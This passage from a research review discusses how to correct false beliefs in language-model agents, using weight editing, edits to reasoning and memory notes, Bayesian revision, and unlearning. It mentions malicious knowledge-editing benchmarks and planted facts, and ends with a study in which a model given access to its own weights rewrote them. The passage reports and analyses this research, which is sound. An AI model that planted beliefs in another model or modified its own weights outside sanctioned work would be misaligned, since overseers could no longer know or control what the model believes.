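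A correction in the prompt can still leave the model's other conclusions unchanged. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), weight edits and prompts both reliably changed the fact itself but did much worse on questions that needed several steps. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changed one premise of a logic problem after small models had answered it. Some models kept the old conclusion, while others switched to saying the answer was uncertain.

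An agent that has already reasoned from the false belief is especially hard to correct. In an experiment from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent's next command depended on whether a file was locked. The experimenters changed only the file's status in the agent's written reasoning. The agent's decision about whether to move the file changed in only one case across two models. One edited text listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still contained the conclusion that `report.txt` was the only unlocked file.

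Doyle's truth maintenance system would have withdrawn that conclusion along with the belief it rested on. A language model has no such mechanism, so the engineer would do better to give the correction to a fresh copy of the agent than to insert it into an old conversation.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that other edits to written reasoning did strongly redirect agents' preferences in a simple grid world, far more than edits to an internal representation linked to how decisive the agent was. Text edits may work when they change the agent's plan and not just one of its premises, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks. The grid-world study also found that changes in the correctness of the agent's stated beliefs explained only a small part of the changes in its actions.

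### When one correction allows two revisions

Even with a perfect editing method, we would still need to know what else to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a single corrected sentence usually doesn't determine those other changes. For example, someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are from somewhere else.

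The same problem can arise on the shared disk. Suppose the agent believes that a script owns `tmp_march` and that an employee, Maya, owns `results_march`. It plans to delete whatever the script owns and keep whatever Maya owns. The engineer then tells it, correctly, that the two folders have the same owner. The agent could conclude that the script owns both and delete both, or that Maya owns both and keep both. Either way, it accepts the correction and gives up exactly one old belief, so it can't choose between the two conclusions by preferring smaller changes.

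We can use the agent's earlier confidence in its two beliefs to decide which one is mistaken. If the script and Maya are the only possible owners, and those beliefs were independent, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Confidence that the script owned `tmp_march` | Confidence that Maya owned `results_march` | Script owns both, after the correction | Maya owns both, after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
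| 90% | 80% | 69% | 31% |
| 70% | 95% | 11% | 89% |

So the problem has a definite solution for an agent with known degrees of confidence. But a language model may express confidence through the probability it gives an answer or through words such as "I'm fairly sure", and it isn't clear which an editor should change. The 2024 paper also questions whether a model has a single set of beliefs to revise, since it may be imitating different authors in different contexts. Training models to give truthful and consistent answers probably pushes them towards one set of beliefs, though nobody knows how far.

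One practical reply is to make the correction longer than a sentence. The long descriptions that Slocum and colleagues wrote for their planted facts served partly to settle questions such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year. The engineer could likewise say that Maya owns both folders. Another reply is that the agent needn't resolve every consequence before it acts. The chance that Maya owns both folders is high enough in either row of the table that the agent should check before deleting anything.

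These replies don't help if the model ignores clear consequences. To test this, Hase and colleagues trained a small model on statements about an invented world, where someone's education made certain occupations more likely. They then edited individual facts and compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The model gave the new answer to almost every edited question. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million parameters and the researchers used one editing method, so larger models may do better.

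They also point out that most editing tests turn true beliefs into false ones, and that earlier work found this easier than correcting a model's real mistakes. Success rates from such tests may therefore overstate how often the engineer's correction would work.

### From a stated reason to better behaviour

No published study appears to have used an agent's stated reason for a bad action to find the false belief behind it, corrected that belief in the weights, and shown that the agent then acts better in new situations. A few studies complete large parts of this sequence.

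The closest work that changes a model's weights is *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, which dealt with question answering. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers had it state a belief that would lead from the question to its answer. One model answered that the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, had the best camouflage in the Sahara, and gave the belief that gyrfalcons blend into the sand there. Further training made such beliefs less likely and beliefs that led to the right answers more likely.

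Accuracy on new questions rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points across three small models and three sets of questions. When the researchers trained the models the same way on the answers alone, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points. This is good evidence that the explanations contained something useful that the answers didn't.

The results are weaker evidence that the method found the beliefs behind the errors. The model produced each belief to fit an answer it had already given, and nobody checked whether the belief was plausible or had caused the answer. The gains may have come largely from strengthening true beliefs, which required knowing the right answers. The models also began to miss about 4% to 11% of the training questions they had previously answered correctly.

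The results also depended on how the researchers obtained the explanations. They used a search that favoured beliefs from which the model was likely to produce its wrong answer. When they simply asked for an explanation, the training sometimes corrected more of the original errors but gave worse results overall. An agent's ordinary explanation of a bad action is more like the explanations they got by asking.

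Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came closer to the engineer's problem in *Is this machine playing?*, but they edited an agent's notes rather than its weights. They let 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 explore a simulated island for thirty hours each, with text files as their only lasting memory. One agent later built unusually short towers, although it knew how to get extra blocks. According to its notes, placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it should throw them instead.

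The agent had stated this belief, and it was false. The researchers erased every mention of it and ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. But the researchers found the belief by reading the agent's memory, not by asking why a tower was short. This is also a single case, tested on the same island where the agent had formed the belief.

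Another experiment suggests that edits to notes can be quite precise. When the researchers edited a different agent's memory to remove a technique for making extra blocks, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same.

Explicit rules are even easier to repair. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes an agent that follows named rules in simulated household tasks. The fault was again a gap rather than a false belief. Records of the agent's failures showed which rule was missing, and adding a rule took whole families of tasks from complete failure to complete success without breaking tasks the agent could already do.

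A language model can repair a fault in its own weights without having to find a false belief. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters its graded answers, access to its weights and a limited number of test runs. In its best session, it diagnosed a fault and made an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. The fault was that the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space to answer, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or damaged themselves.
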